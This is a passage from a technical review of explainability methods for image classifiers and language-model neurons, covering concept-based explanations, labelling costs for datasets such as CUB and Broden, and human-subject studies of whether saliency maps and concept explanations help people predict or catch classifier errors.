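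ConEx then builds a CAV for each concept as a difference of means, using 100 outlined segments that show it and 100 that show other concepts. The network processes only the outlined pixels, because filling the rest of the image with black or grey would create artificial edges. Using segments also keeps the background out of the CAV. CAVs from segments had an average cosine similarity of 0.68 with new examples of their concepts, compared with 0.59 for CAVs from whole images.

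To explain a photograph, ConEx computes two maps per concept:

presence = max(0, Σₕ cₕAʰ), rescaled to run from 0 to 1

importance = presence × Σₕ max(0, cₕ) × Rʰ

Aʰ is feature map h, cₕ is the CAV's entry for that map, averaged over positions, and Rʰ is the map's relevance to the class, computed by layer-wise relevance propagation. Because the concept and relevance terms are multiplied, a region counts only if it contains the concept and is relevant to the class. ConEx then blacks out the concept's region and uses the relative fall in the class's probability as the concept's weight. If the probability of "western grebe" drops from 0.9 to 0.6 when the beak is blacked out, the concept "yellow beak" gets a weight of 0.33. The final map is the sum of all the importance maps, each multiplied by its concept's weight.

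This weight measures the effect of a region, not of the property it is named after. Blacking out a yellow beak removes its shape as well as its colour, so "yellow beak" would still get a high weight if the classifier relied only on shape. Recolouring the beak would separate the effect of colour from that of shape.

More seriously, the maps can hide shortcuts. If the classifier recognized grebes by the water around them, relevance propagation might highlight the water, but ConEx would multiply that relevance by zero unless one of its phrases covered water. Such a phrase is unlikely to remain, because ConEx's filter discards phrases whose outlines miss the object. Elisha and colleagues present their maps as "effective at excluding spurious correlations", but if a classifier relies on a spurious correlation, a faithful map has to show it.

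ConEx nevertheless beat every saliency method in the comparison. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it scored 59.1 on insertion (higher is better) and 8.5 on deletion (lower is better, because this test removes pixels). The runner-up, an earlier method from the same group, scored 58.0 and 9.5, and Grad-CAM scored 54.8 and 12.7. These tests favour ConEx because it already uses a deletion test to weight its concepts. With SHAP in place of relevance propagation, ConEx scored 57.0 on insertion, compared with 47.5 for SHAP alone, so much of the gain comes from the rest of the procedure.

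The FunnyBirds benchmark avoids some of this problem because its network was trained on images of birds with parts missing. ConEx scored 0.64 for how correctly its map ranked the parts, and the next best method scored 0.61. But ConEx was given the benchmark's five body parts as its concepts, information that the other methods did not get.

They also tested whether people could understand the concepts. Each of 58 participants saw photographs with one concept highlighted and tried to match it to one of five sets of example images from the same class. They chose correctly 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with ACE and 34% with MCD. They found 70% of ConEx's concepts recognizable, compared with 50% for ACE and 62% for MCD. This is good evidence that people find the concepts coherent, but the participants didn't have to predict what the classifier would do.

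For vision transformers, ConEx can build CAVs and score how much a concept matters to a class in general, but it can't make a map for an individual photograph, because attention mixes information between patches. ConEx is also slower than Grad-CAM and inherits the mistakes of Grounded SAM.

### Translating a classifier's vector into text

Other methods skip the concept directions and translate the classifier's activation into a space where it can be compared with text. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis do this without CLIP in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, because a translation through CLIP may describe how CLIP represents the photograph rather than how the classifier does. Their method, TextUnlock, trains a small network to turn the frozen classifier's activation into a vector of the same size as those from a sentence encoder, a model that places texts with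 similar meanings close together. Training compares this vector with the encoder's vectors for "an image of a goldfish" and the other class names, and adjusts the small network until the similarities reproduce the classifier's own probabilities. This requires photographs but no labels.

The translation keeps nearly all of the accuracy. Over 40 classifiers the average loss was about 0.2 percentage points, and a ResNet-50 went from 76.1% to 75.8%. Once training is over, the translated vector a′ can be compared with any phrase, including ones that never appeared in training. Sammani and colleagues use this to build a bottleneck from 20,000 common English words, without training a new head:

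logit for a class = Σₖ cos(a′, tₖ) × cos(tₖ, u)

Here tₖ is the text vector of word k and u is the text vector of the class name. If a photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to "fins", and "fins" has a similarity of 0.5 to "goldfish", then "fins" adds 0.3 to the goldfish logit. For the ResNet-50, this bottleneck is 73.9% accurate.

The classifier stays frozen, but the explanation describes the bottleneck, a new predictor with different outputs. Sammani and colleagues argue that the bottleneck preserves the classifier's reasoning because it is trained to match the classifier's full set of probabilities. But two models can produce the same outputs through different reasoning, as Rudin's race example shows.

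The training target also limits what the words can reveal. There are 1,000 class names, usually more than the number of entries in the text vector, so if the match were exact, the class probabilities alone would normally determine the translated vector. Two photographs with the same probabilities would then get the same words, even if the classifier recognized one grebe by its eye and the other by the water. In practice the match isn't exact, so the translated vector may carry some other information, but the method doesn't encourage this.

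The weight of each word comes from the sentence encoder and doesn't depend on the classifier. In one photograph of a dumbbell, the top concept was "lift arm on the side". Sammani and colleagues read this as a known bias, since most training photographs of dumbbells show an arm. They may be right, but a sentence encoder would connect dumbbells with lifting arms even if the classifier ignored the arm. Removing the arm from the photograph would better test whether the classifier uses it.

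TEXTER, the method in *Zero Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision Critical Features*, describes a classifier's decision in words without changing the classifier. It first tries to isolate the features the classifier used, by applying integrated gradients to the activations and picking the six units that contributed most to the logit. It then generates an artificial image that activates those units strongly, translates the classifier's activation for this image into CLIP's space, and picks the closest phrases from a list of 130. For a photograph of a cat on cushions, it chose "whisker spots".

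The artificial images contain evidence for the predicted class. A ResNet-50 gave 92% of them the same label as the original photograph. A standard vision transformer did so for only 11%, but this rose to 99% when TEXTER used the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of single units. This is a useful check, although an image designed to activate units that raise the score for "cat" would often be labelled "cat" whatever was in the photograph.

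The evidence for the phrases is weaker. The main comparison measures how well each method's phrases match TEXTER's artificial images, which favors TEXTER. Even so, its phrases for the ResNet-50 scored 0.227 on CLIP similarity, compared with 0.205 for phrases drawn at random from the list. The list is also limited to phrases that a language model or an image-and-text model suggested for the class. When a classifier mistook a water snake for a stick insect, TEXTER gave "slender antennae" as a reason, and the researchers inferred that twigs in the background had looked like limbs. That is plausible, but most of the phrases listed for "stick insect" would describe insects anyway.

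The Max Planck Institute for Informatics announced a related system, the Language-aligned Concept Foundation Model, in November 2026. According to idw's *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026), the system adds an "explanatory layer" to models trained on images and text. A small trained network translates the vector of each image patch into named concepts, so the system can show which regions its explanation refers to. Such a layer is architecture-preserving if it only reads the vectors and the original model still makes the predictions. If the predictions come from the translated concepts instead, the result is a new model with built-in explanations, like FaCT, which four members of the same team developed.

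### Are the neurons of a language model readable?

The feed-forward network in each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons, too many for people to label by hand. In 2023 a project that Nick Cammarata started at OpenAI automated the labeling. One language model generated a description of a neuron from passages that activated it. A model then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other text. The description scored high if the predictions rose and fell with the real activations. For example, predictions of 0, 9, 0 and 0 for real activations of 0, 8, 0 and 1 have a correlation of 0.99.

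In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that the project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In the same year, Anthropic rated neurons in a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

Results like these convinced many researchers that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, an idea known as superposition. They turned to sparse autoencoders, whose features are easier to name. But an autoencoder is a second model that approximates the original network, so the names of its features describe that network less directly.

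Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in an October 2026 essay that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, since each can have its own meaning. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of these had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many apparently unrelated jobs were extensions of an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

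The essay also revisits Inception v1, the image classifier that provided the best-known evidence for superposition. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports Cammarata's new explanation that the neuron detects a V shape that both share. When Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with more modern architectural features, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

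The retrained image network is the more convincing evidence because only the architecture changed. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job. People can also find a theme after the fact, since almost any two things have something in common. The V-shape explanation can at least be tested, because it predicts that the neuron should respond to V shapes on objects that are neither cats nor cars.

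Descriptions of what activates a neuron can also miss what the neuron does. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have unrelated functions. It was often active when the next word was going to be "boat", which the tool had missed because it used only the preceding text. Like Network Dissection, a score based on predicted activations tests when a neuron is active but not how that affects the output.

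Other researchers gave MIT Technology Review mixed reactions, according to *Media Monitor*. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because knowing what each neuron responds to is a small part of knowing how neurons produce an answer together. Cammarata agrees that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

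An explanation may also need many neurons. A companion paper from Goodfire kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons per layer on each token in one model, and the model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) rose by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number grew about twentyfold. This is compatible with the claim that single neurons are readable, but it means that a complete account of one predicted word in a large model would involve thousands of descriptions.

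Readable neurons would not make every part of a language model readable. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that superposition probably occurs in the vector passed between layers for each token, because that vector has to store much more information than its number of entries would suggest. Linsefors argues that superposition among the neurons as well would create too much interference. If this is right, researchers could name neurons directly but would still need something like a sparse autoencoder for the vectors between layers.

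The best evidence that neuron descriptions are more than labels comes from using them to change a model's behaviour. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the token's vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, then added their vectors to steer open models. This worked about as well as trained steering methods, which would be unlikely if the neurons had no effect on the output. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model through further training. They generally beat keyword search at detecting harmful text but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, although the neurons needed no such examples.

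## How much labelled data does each approach need?

Several methods that describe a frozen network in words need no labelled examples from the user, but a standard concept bottleneck model needs someone to label every training photograph for the presence or absence of each concept. The table omits the class labels used to train the original classifier, since every approach depends on them.

| Approach | Labels needed to produce the explanation | Labels hidden in helper models | Labels needed to check the result |
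|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | None | Usually none | None for deletion and insertion; known parts or outlines for location tests |
| Attention weights | None | None | None for removal tests |
| TCAV | A set of examples per concept, often 30 to 50 | None | Further examples, to test whether the direction detects the concept |
| Network Dissection | Photographs with outlined concepts | None | People's votes on the names |
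| Discovered concepts (CRAFT, sparse autoencoders) | None, but someone must name them | None, unless a model does the naming | None for the numbers; people's judgements for the names |
| Standard concept bottleneck | Every concept on every training image | Class labels from pretraining | Every concept on the test images |
| "Label-free" bottleneck | Class labels only | Captions, boxes and a language model's text | Concept labels for a sample of the task's images |
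| Descriptors for a frozen model (LAD, ConEx) | None | Captions, masks and a language model's text | Concept labels or people's judgements |

The deletion and insertion metrics need no labels because they compare a saliency map with the network's own output. A concept explanation must also name the concept correctly, and checking the name requires a person or a labelled dataset.

### 3.7 million labels for 200 species

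The bird photographs in most of these experiments come from a dataset known as CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, describe how they collected the photographs from Flickr and paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to label 312 yes-or-no attributes in each one:

11,788 photographs × 312 attributes = 3,677,856 labels

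The workers answered fewer questions than that, because the attributes fall into 28 groups and each question covers a whole group. The question about belly colour, for instance, covers 15 attributes. At 28 questions for each of the 11,788 photographs, the total is 330,064 questions. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives the usual split as 5,994 training photographs and 5,794 test photographs, so about half of the labels are used for training.

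*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) prices a Mechanical Turk label at 1.2 cents per image and a bounding box at 3.6 cents. If each of the 28 questions cost as much as an image label, labelling CUB once would cost about $4,000, or about $20,000 if five people answered every question. That is affordable for CUB, but most datasets need their own concepts, and many need experts to recognize them.

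Each photograph in CUB had its attributes labelled by one worker, who was not a bird expert. Koh and colleagues point out that one worker might call a belly red and another might call the same colour rufous. They therefore gave every bird of a species the majority answer for that species, then dropped any attribute present in fewer than 10 species. This left 112 concepts for 200 species, or only 22,400 separate answers, copied across all the photographs. An expert could fill in a table of that size from a field guide without looking at the photographs.

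*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that the cleaned labels agreed with the workers' original answers on about 82% of the pairs of photograph and concept. Keeping only the answers workers were most certain of discarded 45% of the pairs and raised agreement to just 84%. In almost two-thirds of the conflicts, the worker had seen a concept that the species label marked as absent, which can happen when males and females have different plumage. In the rest, the worker had not seen a concept that the species label marked as present, often because the photograph didn't show that part of the bird.

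A model that reproduced the workers' answers exactly would therefore score about 82% against the cleaned labels, while Koh and colleagues' models scored about 97%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score well above 82% only by predicting what is typical of the species. This is probably right for parts that are out of view, but some of the 18% disagreement must come from workers' mistakes that the majority vote corrected.

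They also trained classifiers to name the species from the workers' answers alone. The best was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 76–80% for Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models. A photograph contains finer detail than yes-or-no answers, so the gap doesn't prove that the bottleneck models infer concepts from other cues instead of detecting them. But training on the cleaned labels does encourage this. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted each concept score to a small patch of the photograph, models trained on cleaned labels often used the bird's head to predict concepts about its body, wings and tail.

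Medical labels are more expensive and can be incomplete. In the knee X-ray dataset that Koh and colleagues used, two radiologists assigned the overall arthritis grade, and a third settled certain disagreements. Only one radiologist labelled most of the concepts, and only for patients who had arthritis in at least one knee at some point. For everyone else, the researchers recorded those concepts as absent. They also removed 8 of the 18 concepts because at least 95% of the X-rays lacked them, which left too few positive examples to learn from. They suggest that extra labels may cost less when a doctor has to look at the image anyway.

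### Examples for a concept activation vector

TCAV needs far fewer labels. In one test, Kim and colleagues used a search engine to collect 30 photographs per concept. At that rate, all 112 bird concepts would take 3,360 labels, less than a thousandth of CUB's total. *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (2025) compared 10, 20 and 50 examples per concept and found average importance scores of 0.098, 0.084 and 0.115, with no clear trend. Steady averages don't show that the concept directions were right, however. The researchers chose 20 examples because requiring 50 would have reduced the number of usable concepts from 63 to 43.

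The random photographs in TCAV need no labels, so users can add as many as their computing resources allow. But Wenkmann and Garreau's stability theorem applies to a fixed set of concept examples, so extra random photographs can't make up for unrepresentative concept examples.

Many studies take their examples from Broden ("broadly and densely labelled"), a dataset assembled for *Network Dissection* (2017). It merges five existing datasets into 63,305 images labelled with 1,197 concepts. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so one pixel on a black cat's leg can have the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, 2017). Texture and scene labels apply to whole images, and a program assigned the colour labels.

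In Broden, a colour appears in 59,250 images on average, an object in 491, a texture in 140 and a scene in 38, and some concepts have only 10 examples. Network Dissection can only find concepts that Broden includes, so a unit that responds to something else gets a low score, even if people would recognize what it responds to.

### One network, two explanations

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much an explanation depends on the labelled dataset used to produce it. They explained the same scene classifier with two parts of Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). Their simplest method fitted a weighted sum of labelled concepts to the classifier's predictions. For "hockey arena", the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For "corn field",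 "dog" was important only with Pascal.

The same happened with established methods. Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 neurons (69 by the count in the paper's appendix) very different names with ADE20k than with Pascal. For example, it labelled one neuron a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both named concepts, so neurons that detect two concepts could explain few of these cases. For TCAV, the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.08 across 32 concepts, although both usually detected the concept well. TCAV measures the logit's slope along the vector, so the choice of dataset can change its result.

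The classifier was the same throughout, so the differences came from the photographs. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a concept dataset that resembles the classifier's training data. To check the resemblance without concept labels, they retrained the classifier's last layer on each concept dataset to copy the classifier's own predictions. The retrained version matched those predictions 75.7% of the time with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, which suggests that ADE20k was the better choice but still a poor match.

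### Concepts that are harder to learn than classes

An explanation such as "bathroom, because of the toilet" assumes that the network can recognize a toilet. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect concepts from a network's activations and scored them by average precision, which is high when images that show the concept rank above those that don't. Adjusted for how common each concept or class was, the median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. On CUB it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than any of its five main concepts: toilet (39.9%), shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door (9.6%).

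The bird comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The species scores came from a network trained on the birds, while the concept classifiers used activations from a network trained on ImageNet.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn, and that methods should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This seems too strict, because several weak clues can add up to a reliable answer. If five independent clues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 84% of the time, so the class would be easier to recognize than any of its concepts. A very low score for detecting a concept is still a good reason to doubt an explanation that uses it. If a network can hardly detect screen doors, "screen door" more likely appears in an explanation of "bathroom" because bathrooms often have screen doors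 than because the network used them.

### How many concepts can people handle?

Labelling more concepts also produces longer explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 Mechanical Turk workers for about $800. Each participant saw photographs with explanations for four possible scenes and ticked the concepts they could see. These ticks, weighted as in the explanation, gave a score for each scene. A comparison group instead saw ten example photographs per scene and guessed the classifier's prediction.

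| Explanation | Concepts recognized | Median time per photograph | Classifier's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | — | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants who ticked all the concepts correctly would have been right every time, because the researchers used only photographs for which the true concepts gave the classifier's answer. Mistakes in recognizing concepts therefore lowered accuracy by about 35 percentage points. The small advantage over example photographs is weak evidence of a real difference, since individual results varied widely.

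The researchers recommend a limit of 32 concepts, mainly because 82% of participants, when asked separately which explanations they preferred, chose those with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, while 6% chose 64. The exact number is a rule of thumb, since nobody tried the task with more than 32 concepts and accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32. Still, a limit of 32 is far below the 112 concepts in CUB or the 1,197 in Broden.

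### What "label-free" leaves out

The user of a label-free bottleneck doesn't have to label concepts, but the pretrained models behind it depend on data that other people wrote or labelled. CLIP was trained on text that people had written for other purposes. Object detectors such as Grounding DINO were trained on data that links words to image regions, and segmentation models were trained on masks, which are outlines of objects. Bird models usually start from a network trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs. Caltech, which hosts CUB, warns that CUB and ImageNet overlap, so the network may already have been trained on some of the test photographs.

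When a language model chooses the concepts instead of a person, the explanation can't mention anything the model leaves out. In medicine, someone still needs to know which signs matter and whether a helper model can detect them. Researchers could measure CLIP's poor accuracy on bird concepts only because CUB's labels already existed. A hospital with no labelled scans couldn't run that test, so a helper model's systematic mistakes could enter the explanation unnoticed.

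In *Low-cost concept-based localized explanations*, Fernández-Gutiérrez, Bello and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that accept both images and text could do the labelling without further training. They gave four open models (7 to 32 billion parameters) a region of an image and asked each to name it in one word. For two datasets, the models chose from a list. ADE20K has about 3,000 labels, too many to list, so the models answered freely and a text encoder matched each answer to the nearest label. The table shows the share of exact matches for the smallest and largest models.

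| Dataset | Objects: smallest → largest | Parts: smallest → largest |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-Part (20 kinds of object) | 62.2% → 88.6% | 15.5% → 51.1% |
| LIP (people only) | 81.8% → 97.1% | 14.4% → 48.1% |
| ADE20K | 4.0% → 26.6% | 6.1% → 43.7% |

The paper's abstract reports 62–88% accuracy for objects, which matches the results on PASCAL-Part but not those on ADE20K. LIP is an easy test for objects because the only object is a person. Explanations often depend on parts, such as a beak or an eye, and even the largest model identified parts correctly only about half the time. Using regions that people had annotated also made the task easier. Larger models may do better, and exact matching is strict when thousands of labels are available. But the test didn't cover properties such as "red" or "striped", which many concept explanations need.

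### Labelling only some of the concepts

A compromise is to have people label only some image-concept pairs. *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) described this as largely unexplored for bottleneck models. De Santis and colleagues train their concept layer on a partly filled table of labels from GPT-4.1 and ignore the empty entries. This is safer than recording unlabelled concepts as absent, as the X-ray study had to, because marking a concept absent when it is present trains the model on a false label.

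Other methods choose which labels to collect. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) gives an example from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with 39 concepts per image. A budget of 2,340 labels covers every concept in 60 random images. The paper's method instead draws 95 images, with 3,705 possible labels, and asks people for the 2,340 that a statistical model is least certain about. It skips the other 1,365, where the model is already fairly confident.

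The most uncertain label can be less useful than others if its concept hardly affects the output. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) studies reward models, which score a language model's answers. One of its rules for choosing what to label prioritises concepts that are both uncertain and have a large influence on the score.

Both strategies fail if the model is confidently wrong. A model that has learned to predict "red eye" from the water around a grebe may be confident about every grebe, so neither strategy would select the eye for labelling. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), a survey of models that combine neural networks with logical rules, reports that ordinary uncertainty estimates often don't reveal such mistakes. Methods designed to detect them could reduce the number of labels needed to correct the concepts. Also labelling a small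 random sample would catch some of the model's confident errors.

Using fewer concepts also saves labels. *AnyBottle* (2026) builds its bottleneck from a large pool of unlabelled concepts, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. At each step it adds the concept that best accounts for the bottleneck's current failures, judged against a more accurate model on the same encoder. Easy images need only the first few concepts, and harder ones use more. The concepts' names still need checking, but a short list makes this practical. With 100 test photographs per concept, checking 20 concepts takes 2,000 labels, while checking the 4,521 concepts in the label-free model for ImageNet would take 452,100.

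## Do explanations help people?

Labelling concepts and running helper models is worthwhile only if the explanations help someone. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) asked 20 users of the bird identification app Merlin what they wanted from explanations. The users cared more about practical information than technical details. They hoped explanations would help them decide when to trust the app, get better at identifying birds themselves, give the app better input, and send useful feedback to its developers.

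Experiments usually test whether explanations help people with a specific task, such as predicting the model's output, spotting its mistakes, finding a bias in it, making better decisions with its help, or learning from it. An explanation that helps with one task may not help with another. For example, saliency maps that highlight the water in every grebe photograph may help someone predict that the classifier will label other birds on lakes as grebes, but they won't teach that person to recognize a grebe.

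### Why liking an explanation is not enough

Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs and gets 80 right. A birdwatcher accepts or rejects each label, first without explanations and then with convincing ones.

| | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Correct decisions | All labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 82 | 78 |
| With explanations | 78 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 82 | 94 |

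The explanations raised the birdwatcher's trust, but the birdwatcher made the same number of correct decisions and caught a third as many mistakes. Accepting wrong outputs is called over-reliance. Asking only whether the birdwatcher liked or trusted the explanations would not have revealed it.

People also rate explanations highly even when they get little from them. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 950 Mechanical Turk workers. Participants said that a model without explanations would have to be 6.2% more accurate for them to choose it for a low-risk use, and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk one. Yet many did poorly when they had to use the explanations. Their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5 after they saw their scores.

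In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied people using an AI assistant for the card game blackjack. All players answered the same questionnaire about the quality of the assistant's explanations, including a group who had seen only its suggested moves and no explanations. That group's average questionnaire score was 0.74 out of 1, about the same as that of several groups who had seen explanations.

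### Predicting what the model will do

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether saliency maps help people understand a classifier, using 1,150 participants recruited on Mechanical Turk. Participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted its output for seven new images without maps. Each person did this three times. Hiding the maps during the test matters because a map can give away the answer even when people have learned nothing from it about how the classifier works.

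One group saw no maps, and a control group saw maps of what stands out to the eye, made without the classifier. In the first of three tasks, the classifier told huskies from wolves but relied on backgrounds such as snow and grass. The second classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts struggle to tell apart. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows how often participants correctly predicted the classifier's output, averaged over the three tests. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over no map.

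| Map shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control, made without the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8%* | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0%* | 85.0%* | 55.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4%* | 58.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5%* | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Occlusion (hiding one patch at a time) | 74.9%* | 82.6% | 55.4% |
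| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |

Grad-CAM helped a great deal when the classifier relied on the background, which is large and easy to name. Finer maps did slightly better on leaves, where the evidence includes veins and edges. No map helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. In support, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This is only a correlation over three tasks, but it is consistent with the motivation for concept methods, which aim to show what the evidence is.

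Explanations that use named concepts have not clearly closed that gap. In the study that led Ramaswamy and colleagues to suggest a limit of 32 concepts, people given concept explanations predicted a scene classifier's output only slightly better than people given example photographs.

### Spotting the model's mistakes

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether a classifier's label was right. Everyone saw the photograph, the label, the classifier's confidence, a short definition and three typical images of the predicted class. Some also saw a heat map from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the classifier's confidence. Another group saw a heat map from a program that finds the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. The last group saw the three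 training images of the predicted class that the classifier represented most similarly to the photograph.

| Extra information | Everyday objects and animals (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

A third of these images were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to make the classifier fail. The nearest training images worked best on ImageNet, with a statistically significant advantage over Grad-CAM. No heat map was significantly better than the map that ignored the classifier. On dog breeds, extremal perturbation and the nearest images made people significantly worse at the task. Altered dog photographs caused much of the harm, because any explanation tended to make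 people accept the wrong label. For example, seeing three similar-looking dogs of the wrong breed can easily persuade someone who can't tell the breeds apart.

The researchers also estimated people's accuracy on ordinary photographs and compared it with that of a simple rule that accepts a label whenever the classifier is confident enough. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.8% of the time, people with only a confidence score 84.8%, and the best heat map group 88.8%. On dogs, the rule was right 81.1% of the time. People with heat maps or only a confidence score did worse, while people with the nearest training images reached 82.9%. Among 11 machine learning researchers, those shown the nearest images also did better than those shown Grad-CAM, 76.7% to 68.0%, though each group had only five or six people.

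The HIVE study tested trust in wrong predictions more directly. Participants saw one prediction at a time, with an explanation but without the class name, and judged whether it was correct. With Grad-CAM on bird photographs, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. People still believed 53.6% of the wrong predictions from ProtoPNet, a readable prototype network of the kind Rudin recommends.

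In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct one, which they would do 25% of the time by guessing. With Grad-CAM, they scored 71.2% when the classifier was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, so the explanations were least informative in the cases where people most needed them.

Kim and colleagues attribute the trust in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to see new information as support for what one already believes. But they had no group without explanations, so the study can't show how much of that trust the explanations caused. People may tend to answer "correct" when they don't know. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) adds that HIVE has people give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and doesn't show them some of the numbers that prototype models use. These objections weaken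 HIVE's conclusions about prototype models more than those about Grad-CAM.

### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

Colin and colleagues' husky experiment suggests that maps can reveal a bias. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested a harder case where the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained some classifiers to rely on an artificial signal, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Adding the signal to other images made these classifiers predict the associated class more than 85% of the time.

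They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog breed classifier. Answers ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Half the conditions included a warning about possible false signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training images that most influenced the prediction, or no explanation. The table shows median ratings.

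| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning clearly rejected the flawed model. Without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered the flawed model's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. SmoothGrad and TCAV did not lower the rating of the sound model, so they may have raised some useful doubt. But a neutral rating is not enough to keep a flawed classifier out of use in a hospital.

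This is one of the few experiments that compare a saliency method with a concept method on the same task. Its results favour the concept method, provided someone thinks of the right concept first. When the researchers tested TCAV without participants, it detected the tag and the stripes if they supplied those as concepts, but its scores looked similar for sound and flawed models if they supplied only other concepts. TCAV also had trouble detecting blur, even when they tested for it.

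Saliency maps highlighted the tag in flawed models but often in sound ones too, much like the maps that marked watermarks regardless of training. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may still be effective for finding unknown shortcuts. Even if an explanation contains a trace of the shortcut, a person has to notice it and understand what it means.

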